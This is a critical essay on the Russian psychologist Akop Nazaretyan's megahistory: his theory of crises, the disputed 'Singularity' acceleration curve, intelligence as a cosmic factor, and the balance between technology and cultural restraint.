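# Akop Nazaretyan on the cosmic role of intelligence and the Fermi paradox

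## Who Nazaretyan was and how he explained evolution

Akop Nazaretyan was a Moscow psychologist who wrote about the history of the universe and the place of intelligence in it. He argued that living systems and societies grow more complex because their own activity damages the surroundings they depend on, and they must change to survive. Intelligence is a product of that process. He saw no physical law that ultimately limits what it can control, so he thought it could one day affect the development of the whole universe. But the stronger a society's technology, the better its restraints on violence and waste must be, and a civilization whose restraints fall too far behind destroys itself. Crises of this kind have come at ever shorter intervals on Earth, and Nazaretyan expected a decisive one in the twenty-first century. If few or no civilizations survive theirs, that would explain why astronomers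 have found no sign of anyone else.

The puzzle behind that last step is the Fermi paradox, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked in the early 1950s where the other civilizations were. The physicist Alexander Panov writes in *Post-singular Evolution and Post-singular Civilizations* that if intelligent life is normal in the Galaxy and technology develops elsewhere as fast as it has on Earth, then the Galaxy should be full of advanced civilizations and we should see them in every direction. We see none. SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, looks for their signals or other traces of their technology. In *The Polyfurcation Century*, Nazaretyan (2018) remarked that astronomers were by then finding a couple of new planets a week, several of them rather like Earth, but still had not detected any sign of intelligent activity.

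### From psychology to megahistory

Nazaretyan died on 15 February 2019, aged seventy. In the memorial essay *А. П. Назаретян и универсальная эволюция*, Panov (2019), a friend and collaborator, traces Nazaretyan's work back to a psychologist's question: how could nature have produced the human mind despite the second law of thermodynamics? Under that law, the entropy of an isolated system, roughly its disorder, does not fall, and the system drifts towards equilibrium, where differences have evened out and nothing more happens. A thinking brain is very far from that state. The question led Nazaretyan from the mind to the evolution of life, and then to the evolution of matter since the Big Bang.

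He gave his first long answer in *Intelligence in the Universe* (1991). He returned to the subject in *Civilizational Crises in the Context of Universal History* (2001), a 2004 book, and *Nonlinear Future* (2013, revised in 2014 and 2015). He also wrote on crowd psychology and politics, edited journals, and worked at the Institute of Oriental Studies of the Russian Academy of Sciences. Panov recalled that the 2001 book made him feel like a complete idiot for not having seen its point before. He is therefore a sympathetic source, but also the one with the best inside knowledge of the theory.

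Nazaretyan called his field megahistory, the study of cosmic, biological and human history as one process since the Big Bang. The historian David Christian introduced the more common English name, Big History. *Western and Russian Traditions of Big History* (Nazaretyan, 2005) explains why the subject came so late. Vladimir Vernadsky, the Russian scientist who did much to show that life reshapes the Earth's crust, still believed in an infinite and unchanging universe. Such a universe has no history, so he had to regard evolution on Earth as a local fluctuation that would one day fade. Once twentieth-century cosmology showed that the universe has a history, it made sense to ask whether that history has a direction.

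Nazaretyan thought the Metagalaxy, his usual word for the observable, evolving universe, had moved from more probable states to less probable ones: from hot plasma to stars and organic molecules, from bacteria to vertebrates, and from pebble tools to industry. He described this as a move away from the natural state. He granted that a smaller share of matter takes part at each stage. Most matter never formed atoms, few atoms ended up in organic molecules, and very few living things built societies.

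Nazaretyan thought evolution had a direction but, unlike many earlier writers on progress, he did not think it had a destination. He saw what people call progress as a by-product of systems resisting change. He also thought natural selection alone was not enough to explain it because, as Panov reports the argument, "fitter" does not mean "more advanced", and bacteria still survive alongside more complex life. He needed a mechanism that would push some systems towards greater complexity without any of them aiming at it.

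### Staying away from equilibrium

The mechanism starts from sustainable non-equilibrium, the state of a system that works continually to stay out of equilibrium with its surroundings. An animal, unlike a stone, must keep feeding, breathing and repairing itself, or it soon reaches the temperature and chemistry of its surroundings. The Soviet biophysicist Ervin Bauer introduced the concept in the 1930s, and Nazaretyan took it up through the chemist Ilya Prigogine and the systems theorist Erich Jantsch. It is consistent with the second law of thermodynamics because, as Erwin Schrödinger pointed out in the 1940s, an organism maintains its own order by increasing disorder elsewhere.

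Nazaretyan also used this to explain how minds arose. An organism has to draw energy from outside without becoming a source of energy for something else. To do this it must find its way about, anticipate events and organize its behaviour, which requires some model of its world. Competition for food and energy favoured organisms with better models, and over a very long time the models became minds. As evidence, he cited Vernadsky's index of brain development in vertebrates. With today's fauna set at 1, the fauna of 25 million years ago scores 0.5 and that of 67 million years ago 0.25.

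The index records that brains grew, but it cannot show that information is a cause in its own right. Nazaretyan wanted to add this idea to Western versions of Big History. He complained that they explained everything by matter and energy and treated the mind as a side effect.

### How a crisis works

If a system maintains order inside itself by creating disorder outside, its success can damage its surroundings. Nazaretyan borrowed the term endo-exogenous crisis from ecology for a crisis in which a system is threatened by changes it has made to its environment. For example, a population with plenty of food grows and does more of whatever keeps it alive, which uses up its resources and degrades its habitat. The old methods yield less and then begin to do harm, as when hunters respond to a shortage of game by hunting harder and make the shortage worse. Unless the population can move elsewhere,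 it has reached what he called a polyfurcation, a point from which several different futures are possible.

In *Mega-History and the Twenty-First Century Singularity Puzzle*, Nazaretyan (2017) sorts these futures into three kinds. He took the vocabulary from complexity theory, in which an attractor is a state towards which a system tends.

- With a **simple attractor**, the system breaks down into something less complex or disappears.
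- With a **horizontal attractor**, it settles at the level it has reached. Nazaretyan thought this could only be a reprieve, since a system that stops changing degrades in the long run.
- With a **vertical attractor**, it regains stability at a higher level of complexity, further from equilibrium than before.

In the 2005 article he named only collapse and the move to greater complexity, so he seems to have added the horizontal case later. It makes the theory less tidy but more believable, because many societies have gone long periods without collapsing or advancing.

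Nazaretyan's best-known example is the shift from hunting to farming. In the Upper Paleolithic, from about 40,000 years ago, people had spears, snares and other advanced hunting gear. Many large animals died out at the end of the last ice age. Nazaretyan looked for the cause in the hunters' own actions, whereas scholars have often blamed the climate or another outside shock. Panov describes the resulting crisis as almost planetary in scale and credits farming with saving the hunters and gatherers from extinction. Farming fed more people from the same land, but it also took them further from the natural state, since a field is far more artificial than a hunting ground. Nazaretyan drew the general lesson that people had never overcome a major crisis of this type by going back to nature, and he did not expect them to overcome the present one that way either.

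The example illustrates the steps clearly but does not prove them. The climate changed at the same boundary, and the order of events fits a crisis caused by hunters, warming, or both.

According to Nazaretyan's rule of surplus diversity, when a system's old methods fail, the solution comes from something the system already has. A system carries many traits and habits that contribute little to its survival, and some may even do slight harm. In a crisis, one of these turns out to be what the system needs, and selection makes it central, so nothing has to foresee the crisis. Panov applies the rule to science. The ancient world had elements of the scientific method, but people then relied mainly on philosophy, religion and art to understand things. Science became more important when Europe had to overcome the agrarian crisis of the late Middle Ages, and it later drove the industrial revolution.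 The rule implies that a more varied system has better chances, and that a society which eliminates everything that seems useless may lose what it will need in the next crisis. But one can identify the useful surplus only afterwards, so the rule has little predictive value beyond the advice to keep variety.

According to the law of delayed dysfunction, every advance eventually brings a new crisis, because a more complex system does more work to maintain itself and so degrades its surroundings faster. Farming rescued the hunters, but several thousand years later medieval Europe had a severe farming crisis. The crisis an advance causes need not be the next one to occur. Panov points out that others came in between, including the extreme bloodshed of wars after people learned to work iron. In that crisis, weapons had developed faster than the customs that restrain their use, and Nazaretyan based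 his law of techno-humanitarian balance on crises of this type.

The law of delayed dysfunction is hard to test because it sets no time limit on the delay, so almost any later trouble can count as the result of an earlier success. A proper test would require knowing when crises should occur, and Nazaretyan believed that other researchers had found this out.

### The acceleration curve

The Australian economist Graeme Snooks proposed in 1996 that each great transformation of life had lasted a third as long as the one before. Panov presented a more exact version in Moscow in November 2003, and the American inventor Ray Kurzweil published similar graphs in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Nazaretyan treated these as three independent discoveries of one law. The law covers only the history of life on Earth. In his account, the universe as a whole evolved more and more slowly until about ten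 billion years ago, when heavy elements from the first stars made a richer chemistry possible.

Panov listed nineteen "biospheric revolutions", from the origin of life to the computer, and fitted one formula to their dates:

tₙ = t∗ − T / αⁿ

Here n is the number of the transition, counting the origin of life as 0, and tₙ is its date. T is the length of the whole period, about four billion years. The coefficient α is how many times shorter each interval is than the one before, and Panov found it to be 2.67. The date towards which the series converges, t∗, is called the Singularity.

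An example shows why there has to be such a date. If one interval lasts 100 years and α is 2.67, the next ones last about 37, 14, 5 and 2 years, and the one after that about nine months. However many more intervals follow, the total never exceeds 160 years. An endless series of revolutions would therefore fit into a finite time, and the curve of their frequency would become vertical at the end of it.

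With Panov's date for the Singularity, 2004, the formula gives these results for some of the transitions on his list:

| n | Transition | Date on Panov's list | Date from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Origin of life | 4 billion years ago | 4 billion years ago |
| 1 | Oxygen crisis | 1.5 billion years ago | 1.5 billion years ago |
| 2 | Cambrian explosion | 590–510 million years ago | 561 million years ago |
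| 4 | Mammals succeed the dinosaurs | 66 million years ago | 79 million years ago |
| 7 | First stone tools | 2.0–1.6 million years ago | 4.1 million years ago |
| 12 | Farming | 12,000–9,000 years ago | 30,000 years ago |
| 15 | Start of the Middle Ages | 400–630 CE | about 400 CE |
| 18 | Information revolution | 1950 | about 1920 |

The fit is striking for one line of arithmetic covering four billion years, but it is loose. The formula misses the beginning of farming by a factor of about three, and a slightly different T would shift the errors without removing them.

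The curve's fit is too loose to support one inference Nazaretyan drew from it. He argued that the great transitions followed a regular pattern even though meteorites, volcanic eruptions and climate changes occurred throughout the four billion years, so the causes must lie inside the evolving system, as his theory of crises requires. But the pattern leaves thirteen million years of slack at the extinction of the dinosaurs, too much to distinguish an internal crisis from an asteroid impact. Panov's sources for the list include the 1980 paper by Luis Alvarez and colleagues, which argued for an extraterrestrial cause of that extinction. If the paper is right, at least one transition on the curve was an accident, so the curve can't be used to rule out external causes.

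Panov and Nazaretyan also gave different dates for the Singularity. Panov put it at 2004, give or take 15 years. Nazaretyan wrote in 2017 and 2018 that the researchers had almost unanimously arrived at the middle of the twenty-first century. Panov did add that the Singularity should be understood as a period, roughly the first half of the century, rather than a point. He described it as a "crisis of crises" and its infinite value as a mathematical artifact. This period is closer to the date Nazaretyan reported, but Panov's calculation did not produce a mid-century date.

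### Korotayev's criticism

Andrey Korotayev, a Moscow scholar of long-run social change, rechecked the calculations. In *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications* (2018), he objects that Nazaretyan credited his sources with a forecast they did not make. Snooks never calculated a singular date. Kurzweil treated the curve as exponential, and an exponential curve never becomes infinite at a particular date. Panov did calculate a date, but it was 2004. Nazaretyan also overlooked that Panov soon turned to studying how scientific and technological growth slows down.

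Korotayev then fitted a simple hyperbola, in which the rate of transitions equals a constant divided by the time left before the Singularity. The best-fitting date for the Singularity was 2027 with Panov's list and 2029 with a separate list by the physicist Theodore Modis, which Kurzweil had used. Each fit accounts for more than 99.8 percent of the variation. The constant is close to 2 in both cases, so there is about one great transition per century when two hundred years remain, and about one per million years when two million years remain.

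He was sceptical at first and had many complaints about how Modis and Panov chose and dated their events, but the agreement between their results changed his mind. The two had worked independently and from entirely different sources, and for long stretches their lists barely match. Their agreement is therefore real evidence that the result does not depend on one man's choice of events. It is weaker evidence that the pattern exists in nature, because two people who both know the recent past better than the remote past will both list recent events more densely. The method also improves the fit, since the gap between one event and the next is always part of the time left before the end, so the two quantities must shrink together.

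Korotayev thinks the Singularity is most likely an inflection point, after which change continues but no longer speeds up. His model for this is the growth of world population. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues showed that population had followed a hyperbola for nearly two thousand years, and that the curve would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. From the early 1970s, the actual population fell below the curve. Korotayev's version of the formula gives more than 12 billion people for 2010, when there were about seven billion, and over 100 billion for 2025.

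Korotayev cites calculations by Alexey Fomin that population grew about 2.8 times between one revolution and the next, close to the factor by which the intervals shortened. More people meant more inventors, whose inventions let the population grow further. If that loop drove the acceleration of human history, the end of rapid population growth should slow it down. But the argument covers only the human part of the curve, and the studies Korotayev cites for a slowdown in technology and the economy all date from 2018 or earlier, so they cannot show what has happened since.

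Later writers have mostly kept the inflection interpretation. Korotayev republished his analysis in 2025 with the same conclusion, and *Tickling the Dragon's Tail of Complexity* also starts from the view that the hyperbolic trend will not continue. However, in *The Singularity in Big History*, their overview of the debate, Korotayev and LePoire leave open whether the pace will rise further, level off or collapse, and they note that some contributors see no pattern at all.

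Nazaretyan did not believe that evolution would reach infinite speed either. He wrote that it plainly could not continue by the rule it had followed for four billion years. He and Korotayev disagree about what happens when that rule ends. Nazaretyan expected a phase transition comparable to the origin of life, with collapse as one of the possible results. Korotayev reads the end of the rule as an inflection point, after which civilization could carry on inventing things at a slower pace. This resembles Nazaretyan's horizontal attractor, except that Korotayev sees no reason why it should end in decay. The disagreement can't be settled mathematically, because a formula that stops working at a certain date contains no information about what comes after.

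### What depends on the date

Much of Nazaretyan's argument does not depend on particular dates. Systems can undermine their own surroundings whether crises come every century or every ten thousand years. His claims that stronger technology calls for stronger restraint, and that intelligence could in time act on a cosmic scale, do not depend on dates either. His hypothesis that planetary civilizations pass through a kind of natural selection requires only that each of them faces a crisis it may not survive.

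The urgency depends on the date. Without it, the curve gives no reason to think that the decision falls within the next few decades, or that people now alive will settle how four billion years of evolution turn out. Nazaretyan had other reasons for concern about this century, above all that destructive technologies were becoming cheaper and slipping out of governments' control. Those reasons support a warning, but they don't show that the present crisis is the last one.

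Panov supposes that evolution speeds up in the same way on every planet that produces intelligence. This matters for explaining the silence of the universe, because a civilization would then reach its most dangerous period within decades of building its first radio transmitters and would have very little time to be noticed before it. The argument requires the acceleration to be real and not peculiar to the Earth, but it does not require the Singularity to fall in 2004, 2027 or 2050. The Earth is the only known example from which to judge whether evolution would speed up in the same way elsewhere.

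## Intelligence as a cosmological factor

Nazaretyan first made his claim about the cosmos at length in *Intelligence in the Universe* (1991). Nazaretyan (2013), in *Середина XXI века* ("The middle of the twenty-first century"), says the book argued that a creative mind can in principle solve technical problems of any scale and complexity, so nobody can rule out intelligent control over processes in the Metagalaxy. Panov adds that the book treats human intelligence as one step in cosmic progress rather than its highest point.

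If the claim is right, physics alone cannot predict the future of the universe. A forecast based only on matter, energy and their laws holds as long as nobody interferes, and whether anybody will is outside the scope of physics. Intelligence would then be a cosmological factor, something that affects how the universe as a whole develops, and not just a side effect of that development.

### Purpose, success and humanity's part

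Since Nazaretyan denied that evolution has a destination, he also rejected the idea that anyone had made the universe for minds. Some scientists have seen the fine balance of the physical constants, without which living cells could not exist, as a sign of design. The astronomer Fred Hoyle spoke of a super-intellect that had experimented with physics. Nazaretyan objected that assuming a goal fixed in advance avoids the hardest question, which is why evolution took such an odd direction. He also cited the philosopher Nikolai Berdyaev, who found the idea of a final aim immoral because it turns all earlier generations into mere steps toward it. Yet Panov writes that Nazaretyan saw the meaning of evolution in the cosmic function that its higher forms have or will one day acquire. This view of why evolution matters does not require that anything planned the result.

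His writings are less clear on whether intelligence must succeed. In the summary of the 1991 book, success is only a possibility. In 2005 Nazaretyan went further and wrote that the universe "cannot always remain free from intellectual influence". Panov also remembers him as firmly convinced that intelligence would become a cosmological factor sooner or later. But the 2013 article also describes a universe in which every civilization destroys itself at some stage of its technological development, so control over the cosmos remains an abstract possibility forever.

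The implementation principle, an assumption from systems theory that every possible event happens somewhere, explains how Nazaretyan could hold both views. If cosmic control is possible, the principle implies that somebody will achieve it. But such control has to be possible in every respect, and he came to suspect that minds may be less able to control themselves than to control matter.

Nazaretyan wrote in 2017 that if the intelligence that arose on Earth destroys itself before it can play a cosmic role, another will take over that role. He quoted the Oxford physicist David Deutsch's guess that it would be "presumably some extraterrestrial intelligence".

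### The argument from problem-solving

Nazaretyan's argument starts from the growing importance of information relative to matter and energy. His evidence from before humans was Vernadsky's index of brain development, which took less time to double the second time than the first. From human history, he cited what he called virtual events, such as new ideas, religious doctrines, works of art and scientific findings. He argued that people's use of these had come to change the Earth more than eruptions and natural climate shifts did. The share of matter taking part in evolution had shrunk, but he thought its influence was growing and already spreading beyond the Earth.

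He connected this with the work of the American astrophysicist Eric Chaisson, who had found that the more complex a system is, the denser the flow of energy through it. Nazaretyan explained this by saying that complex systems are more intelligent and so better at directing energy. In the 2013 article he added that the spontaneous growth of complexity since the Big Bang was ending. He concluded that the universe could develop further, if at all, only under conscious control.

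The trend is real on Earth, but it would have to continue much further for intelligence to matter on a cosmic scale. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, roughly one part in twenty trillion of the Sun's output, and the Sun is one of at least a hundred billion stars in the Galaxy. Nazaretyan therefore needed a reason to think nothing would stop the trend, and as a psychologist he looked for it in the study of how people solve problems.

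Gestalt psychologists found that people often fail to solve a problem because they treat something they could change as fixed. In a well-known puzzle, the solver must make four triangles from six matches, with a whole match for every side. This is impossible if all the matches lie flat, but easy once the solver thinks of standing three of them up to form a pyramid. Solvers who get stuck have assumed, out of habit, that the triangles must lie flat. In Nazaretyan's terms, an uncontrollable constant in one model becomes a controllable variable in a wider one.

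He saw the same thing in the history of engineering. In 2005 he wrote that most technical achievements of the twentieth century would have counted as impossible under the laws of nature as understood in the nineteenth. He said that scientists had since added to those laws and specified them more exactly, not that the laws had turned out false. Engineers had then done what the laws had seemed to rule out. The same held for living things, which had moved from the sea to the land and then into the air.

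He concluded from this that any correctly formulated technical problem can in principle be solved. The conclusion also assumes that the world is infinitely complicated, which he mentions only in passing. If it were not, there might eventually be no wider models left to find.

### Flight and perpetual motion

Heavier-than-air flight fits the argument well. Birds showed that no law of nature ruled it out, yet in 1896 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning. A few years later the astronomer Simon Newcomb pointed out that doubling a flying machine's length, width and height gives it four times the wing area but eight times the weight, so large machines looked hopeless with the engines and materials of the day. His reasoning about size was sound, but he assumed that the power an engine could deliver for its weight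 would stay roughly the same. It soon improved, and the Wright brothers flew in December 1903.

By contrast, no one has built a working perpetual-motion machine, even though physicists have widened their models of energy several times, as Nazaretyan's argument requires. One kind of machine would produce more energy than it takes in, and another would turn the heat of its surroundings entirely into work. The French Academy of Sciences stopped examining such proposals in 1775. Around 1900, radium seemed to give off heat from nowhere. Einstein's work on mass and energy, and later nuclear physics, explained where the heat came from. These discoveries gave engineers a new fuel but did not change the rule that energy has to come from somewhere.

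Nazaretyan was right that information matters in physics, but taking it into account made the second law of thermodynamics harder to evade. In 1867 James Clerk Maxwell imagined a tiny being that watches the molecules of a gas and opens and closes a door so that the fast ones collect on one side. The resulting difference in temperature could drive an engine, apparently through knowledge alone. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, argued that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. His colleague Charles Bennett showed in 1982 that Maxwell's being can't break the second law, because it must eventually clear its memory and so release this heat.

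The match puzzle has the same kind of limit. With five matches instead of six, no change of viewpoint helps, because five matches can make at most two such triangles, whether laid flat or arranged in three dimensions.

The argument therefore cannot be used to distinguish a practical limit from a law of nature. In 1890 a sensible engineer might have called both machines impossible, and nothing in the psychology of problem-solving would have shown which judgment would prove right. The argument depends on what "correctly formulated" means. If a correct formulation may not conflict with the laws of nature, the conclusion is reasonable, but all the limits set by those laws remain. If it may conflict with them, perpetual motion is a counterexample. Deutsch avoids the difficulty in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he holds that people can achieve anything the laws of nature do not forbid,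 given the right knowledge. Nazaretyan's 2018 claim that psychologists had shown "any boundaries were creatively surmountable" goes further than experiments with puzzles can establish.

A defender could reply that today's laws may be approximations. Even the conservation of energy has a restricted domain, since in general relativity an expanding universe has no well-defined total energy. This is a good reason not to call any known law final, but it doesn't give us grounds to expect that the particular laws preventing cosmic control will turn out to have exceptions that allow it.

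### The far future

Nazaretyan's opponents thought that mind was a passing side effect of matter. He took the physicist Steven Weinberg as their spokesman and reported him as saying that only awareness of the inevitable end gives the farce of human existence a touch of high tragedy. Weinberg actually wrote, at the close of *The First Three Minutes* (1977), that the effort to understand the universe is one of the few things that lift human life a little above farce and give it some of the grace of tragedy. Nazaretyan was still broadly right about Weinberg's outlook, because Weinberg did describe a universe that is indifferent to people and will end in cold or in heat.

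David Christian, who gave Big History its name, was a more awkward opponent because he worked in Nazaretyan's own field. According to Nazaretyan, Christian held that societies like ours are close to the most complex things the universe can produce, and that the stars will eventually go out, leaving no energy to sustain living and thinking matter. Nazaretyan called this the old theory of heat death, slightly reworded.

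The physicist Freeman Dyson had already tried to answer Weinberg with a calculation. In *Time Without End* (1979) he asked whether life could last forever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He assumed that living things could adapt to any temperature and that their speed of thought would be proportional to it. The power they need would then be proportional to the square of the temperature. At half the temperature, they would think half as fast on a quarter of the power, so each thought would take half as much energy.

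The difficulty is waste heat. A creature's ability to radiate heat falls with the cube of the temperature, faster than its heat production, so below some temperature a creature that never rests would overheat. Dyson proposed that life could hibernate, thinking for a while and then stopping while it continued to cool. On a suitable schedule, a finite store of energy would be enough for an unlimited number of thoughts. A society as complex as present-day humanity would need, in total, no more energy than the Sun radiates in a matter of hours.

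In 1998 astronomers found that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, which they attribute to what they call dark energy. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman examined the consequences for Dyson's scheme in *Life, the Universe, and Nothing* (2000). If dark energy stays constant, distant galaxies move permanently out of reach, so any civilization has access to only a finite amount of matter and energy. Empty space also keeps a minimum temperature, about 10⁻³⁰ of a degree above absolute zero. Once life has cooled that far, it can no longer reduce the energy each thought requires, so a finite store of energy allows only a finite number of thoughts. Krauss and Starkman argued that life must end even without the acceleration, partly because a hibernating creature needs a device to wake it, which also uses energy.

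Dyson replied in 2001 that they were right about digital life, which stores its memories in separate units, but that analogue life might still go on for ever. His reply helps only in a universe where life can keep cooling. Katherine Freese and William Kinney answered more directly in 2003, finding that life could last indefinitely if dark energy thins out fast enough as the universe expands. In 2025 the DESI collaboration, which maps millions of galaxies to measure the expansion, reported signs that dark energy is weakening, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to count as a discovery. Even if the signs hold up, they do not show that dark energy will weaken in the way Freese and Kinney's result requires.

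Nazaretyan responded to the prediction of heat death with his general argument about problem-solving and offered no calculations of this kind. His view did not strictly require life to last forever, since a civilization that rearranged galaxies for a trillion years would still be a cosmological factor. But he also wrote of control at any scale, and the accelerating expansion of the universe is a serious obstacle to that. In *The Edges of Our Universe* (2021), the philosopher Toby Ord estimates that anything leaving the Earth today could reach places up to about 16.5 billion light years away. That region holds about a twentieth of the galaxies in the observable universe. Many civilizations scattered through space could together cover more, but most could never exchange messages with one another.

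### Cosmists and physicists

Nazaretyan placed his idea in the tradition of Russian cosmism, which held that humanity would leave the Earth and in time transform the cosmos. Nikolai Fedorov, a Moscow librarian, wanted people to defeat death, bring back their ancestors and settle other worlds. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a provincial schoolteacher, worked out the theory of rocket flight. According to Nazaretyan, thinkers from Condorcet to Engels had accepted that progress must stop when the Earth or the Sun comes to an end, whereas the cosmists believed it could continue elsewhere. But even the cosmists applied evolution only to the future and did not give the universe before humanity a history, which megahistory could now supply.

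According to Nazaretyan, until the end of the twentieth century almost nobody except Soviet scientists and emigrants dared to give mind a role in the cosmos. He named the astrophysicist Igor Novikov and the cosmologist Andrei Linde among the Soviet scientists who did. He wrote that Western scientists changed their minds around 2000, which surprised him because he didn't suppose they had read books in Russian. Dyson's paper contradicts this account. It appeared in a leading American physics journal twelve years before *Intelligence in the Universe*, and in it Dyson makes Nazaretyan's own claim, almost word for word, that nobody can calculate the long-range future of the universe in detail without including the effects of life and intelligence.

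Nazaretyan cited Deutsch, Martin Rees, Paul Davies, Lee Smolin and Michio Kaku as evidence of the change, but not all of them hold the view he attributed to them.

In *The Fabric of Reality* (1997), David Deutsch argues that the usual forecast of the Sun's future contains a hidden assumption about what people will do. Astrophysicists expect the Sun to swell into a red giant in about five billion years, but Deutsch thinks our descendants may by then have both the knowledge and a motive to prevent it. His argument is weaker at the end of the book, where he adopts the physicist Frank Tipler's idea that life could steer a collapsing universe so as to go on thinking without limit. The discovery a year later that the universe's expansion is accelerating made such a collapse unlikely.

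On the cosmic role of intelligence, Smolin's own theory is closer to Weinberg's view than to Nazaretyan's. In *The Life of the Cosmos* (1997), Smolin suggests that black holes give birth to new universes whose physical constants differ slightly from those of the parent. Universes that make many black holes leave many descendants, as in Darwinian selection. Nobody chooses the constants, and life is a by-product of conditions that favour black holes. Nazaretyan attributed to Smolin's "school" the idea that advanced civilizations create new universes through black holes, with constants chosen to suit life, and that these universes crowd out the ones that formed by themselves. Others who built on Smolin's idea added the role of civilizations, among them the mathematician Louis Crane and the astronomer Edward Harrison in the mid-1990s.

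Like Nazaretyan, Davies gives mind a deep place in nature, but in *The Cosmic Blueprint* he finds the impression of design overwhelming, and Nazaretyan wanted to do without design. Kaku's *Physics of the Future* is mostly about the transition to a single planetary civilization that commands the energy of one planet.

In *Our Final Century* (2003), the British astronomer Martin Rees wrote that what happens on Earth this century could decide whether the far future is filled with ever more complex forms of life or with only lifeless matter. He thought the outcome would depend on whether people could live with the technologies they were about to invent. He did not claim that intelligence could control processes at every scale.

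## The balance between technology and self-restraint

Rees's condition that people must learn to live with what they invent is close to Nazaretyan's law of techno-humanitarian balance. According to this law, stronger technology, in production as well as in war, requires stronger restraint. By restraint he meant the values, customs, laws and habits of self-control that keep people from using their tools against one another or ruining the land they live on. Panov recalls that Nazaretyan first called this the "law of evolutionary correlations", in the 1991 book, and sometimes called the renamed law a hypothesis.

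Nazaretyan made two claims, which he separated in 2017. He said he had observed that societies broke down from within when their technology ran ahead of their restraint. He then hypothesized that restraint had kept up in the long run because unbalanced societies destroyed themselves and balanced ones survived. One can accept the observation and still doubt the hypothesis, since people may also learn from a disaster or copy their neighbours without any society dying out. Panov states Nazaretyan's law more strongly, claiming that restraints catch up with technology and then develop alongside it. That doesn't follow from the observation, which could hold even if every society perished.

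### Two kinds of stability

In *Technology, Psychology and Catastrophes* (Nazaretyan, 2009) he put the law into two formulas:

Sᵢ = f₁(R) / f₂(T)

Sₑ = g(T…)

Sᵢ is internal sustainability, a society's ability to avoid catastrophes of its own making. Sₑ is external sustainability, its ability to withstand droughts, earthquakes and invaders. R is the quality of cultural regulation and T is technological potential. T must be greater than zero, because Nazaretyan regarded a group without technology as a herd governed by instinct. In 2009 he was still working out the functions f₁ and f₂, but the argument depends only on each function rising with its variable.

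This example uses invented numbers and two simple functions, Sᵢ = R/T and Sₑ = T/10. Suppose a society is in danger from itself whenever Sᵢ falls below 1.

| Stage | R | T | Sᵢ | Sₑ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the new technology | 12 | 10 | 1.2 | 1 |
| The technology spreads | 13 | 20 | 0.65 | 2 |
| Success goes to people's heads | 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 2 |
| New restraints take hold | 24 | 20 | 1.2 | 2 |

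By the third stage, the society copes twice as well with drought and invasion, but its internal stability is less than half what it was. Restraint must then reach double its original level just to restore Sᵢ.

Nazaretyan's evidence for the second formula was that natural disasters in advanced countries do more financial damage but kill fewer people. For the first formula, he cited two extreme cases. Paleolithic bands had so little technology that crude rules, such as killing some infants to keep numbers down, were enough. In Confucian China, he thought, restraint so far exceeded technology that the society was stable to the point of stagnation.

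### From success to catastrophe

In the third row of the table, restraint falls just when it needs to rise. Nazaretyan's explanation was psychological. A new technology brings easy successes, and people begin to feel that they can do anything and anything is allowed. Their needs grow as fast as they satisfy them. They become impatient for "small victorious wars" against neighbours or nature, and look for opponents who will resist a little but not too much. He called this mood catastrophophilia, a word he took from the philosopher Peter Sloterdijk.

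Strong emotion also makes thinking cruder. Nazaretyan cited experiments by the Russian psychologist Viktor Petrenko, in which people under emotional tension judged things along fewer dimensions than calm people did. He also cited the Yerkes–Dodson law, the finding that strong motivation improves performance on simple tasks but harms it on complicated ones. The society's leaders see its problems as simpler even though they are getting harder. Expansion eventually reaches a limit, but expectations keep rising, and aggression that can no longer be directed abroad turns inward. The society then either collapses or develops new restraints.

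His fullest historical example is iron. Bronze weapons were expensive, so rulers fought with small professional armies, spared their own men and usually killed their captives. Iron weapons were cheap enough to arm the whole male population, but the old habits of killing remained, and kings had the numbers of their victims carved in stone. Nazaretyan thought the loss of men threatened the most advanced states. He saw the Axial Age as the response. In this period, around the middle of the first millennium BCE, prophets and philosophers from Greece to China began to teach universal ideas of good and evil. In his account, war also changed. For example, when Cyrus of Persia took Babylon in 539 BCE, he announced that he had come to protect its people and gods from their own bad king.

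Rulers had once boasted of massacre and now boasted of mercy, which is good evidence that ideals changed. It is poor evidence that fewer people died, because both kinds of inscription were propaganda and the Romans still destroyed Carthage four centuries after Cyrus.

The same sequence occurred on a smaller scale, within a few years, when a tribe of mountain Khmer acquired American rifles during the Vietnam War. According to Nazaretyan, the hunters wiped out the local game and shot one another, and the survivors left the mountains. His only source for this was a Russian article from 1994. The tribe was also living in a war zone, so the rifles may not have been the only cause.

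Nazaretyan found the same euphoria in Europe before the First World War. European armies had lost only 106,000 soldiers in all the colonial wars of the nineteenth century, and photographs from August 1914 show happy crowds in Petrograd, Berlin, Vienna and Paris. But the historian Jeffrey Verhey found that in Germany the enthusiasm was largely confined to parts of the urban population, and that many people were afraid.

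Societies have occasionally restored the balance by giving up a technology instead. In *Beyond ideologies*, Nazaretyan mentions the samurai of Japan, who gave up firearms for about three hundred years. He thought this could only be local and temporary because it left a society defenceless against outsiders who had kept their weapons.

### The first toolmakers

Nazaretyan traced the problem back about 2.5 million years, to *Homo habilis* at Olduvai Gorge in Tanzania. He started from the zoologist Konrad Lorenz's observation that animals with dangerous natural weapons tend to have strong instincts against killing their own kind, whereas weakly armed animals do not need them. A raven will not peck out another raven's eye, but a dove may slowly kill a weaker dove. Nazaretyan compared early hominids to a flock of doves with hawks' beaks, because they still had the instincts of a poorly armed animal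 when they began making stone choppers.

He believed that most such groups killed themselves off. He suggested that the survivors were the anxious and suggestible ones, who feared that the dead would take revenge. This fear restrained killing within the group and made people look after the sick and disabled. It was the first cultural restraint, and it replaced an instinct that had become too weak. As evidence, he cited signs of artificial damage on every known skull fragment of *Homo habilis* and early traces of care for the disabled.

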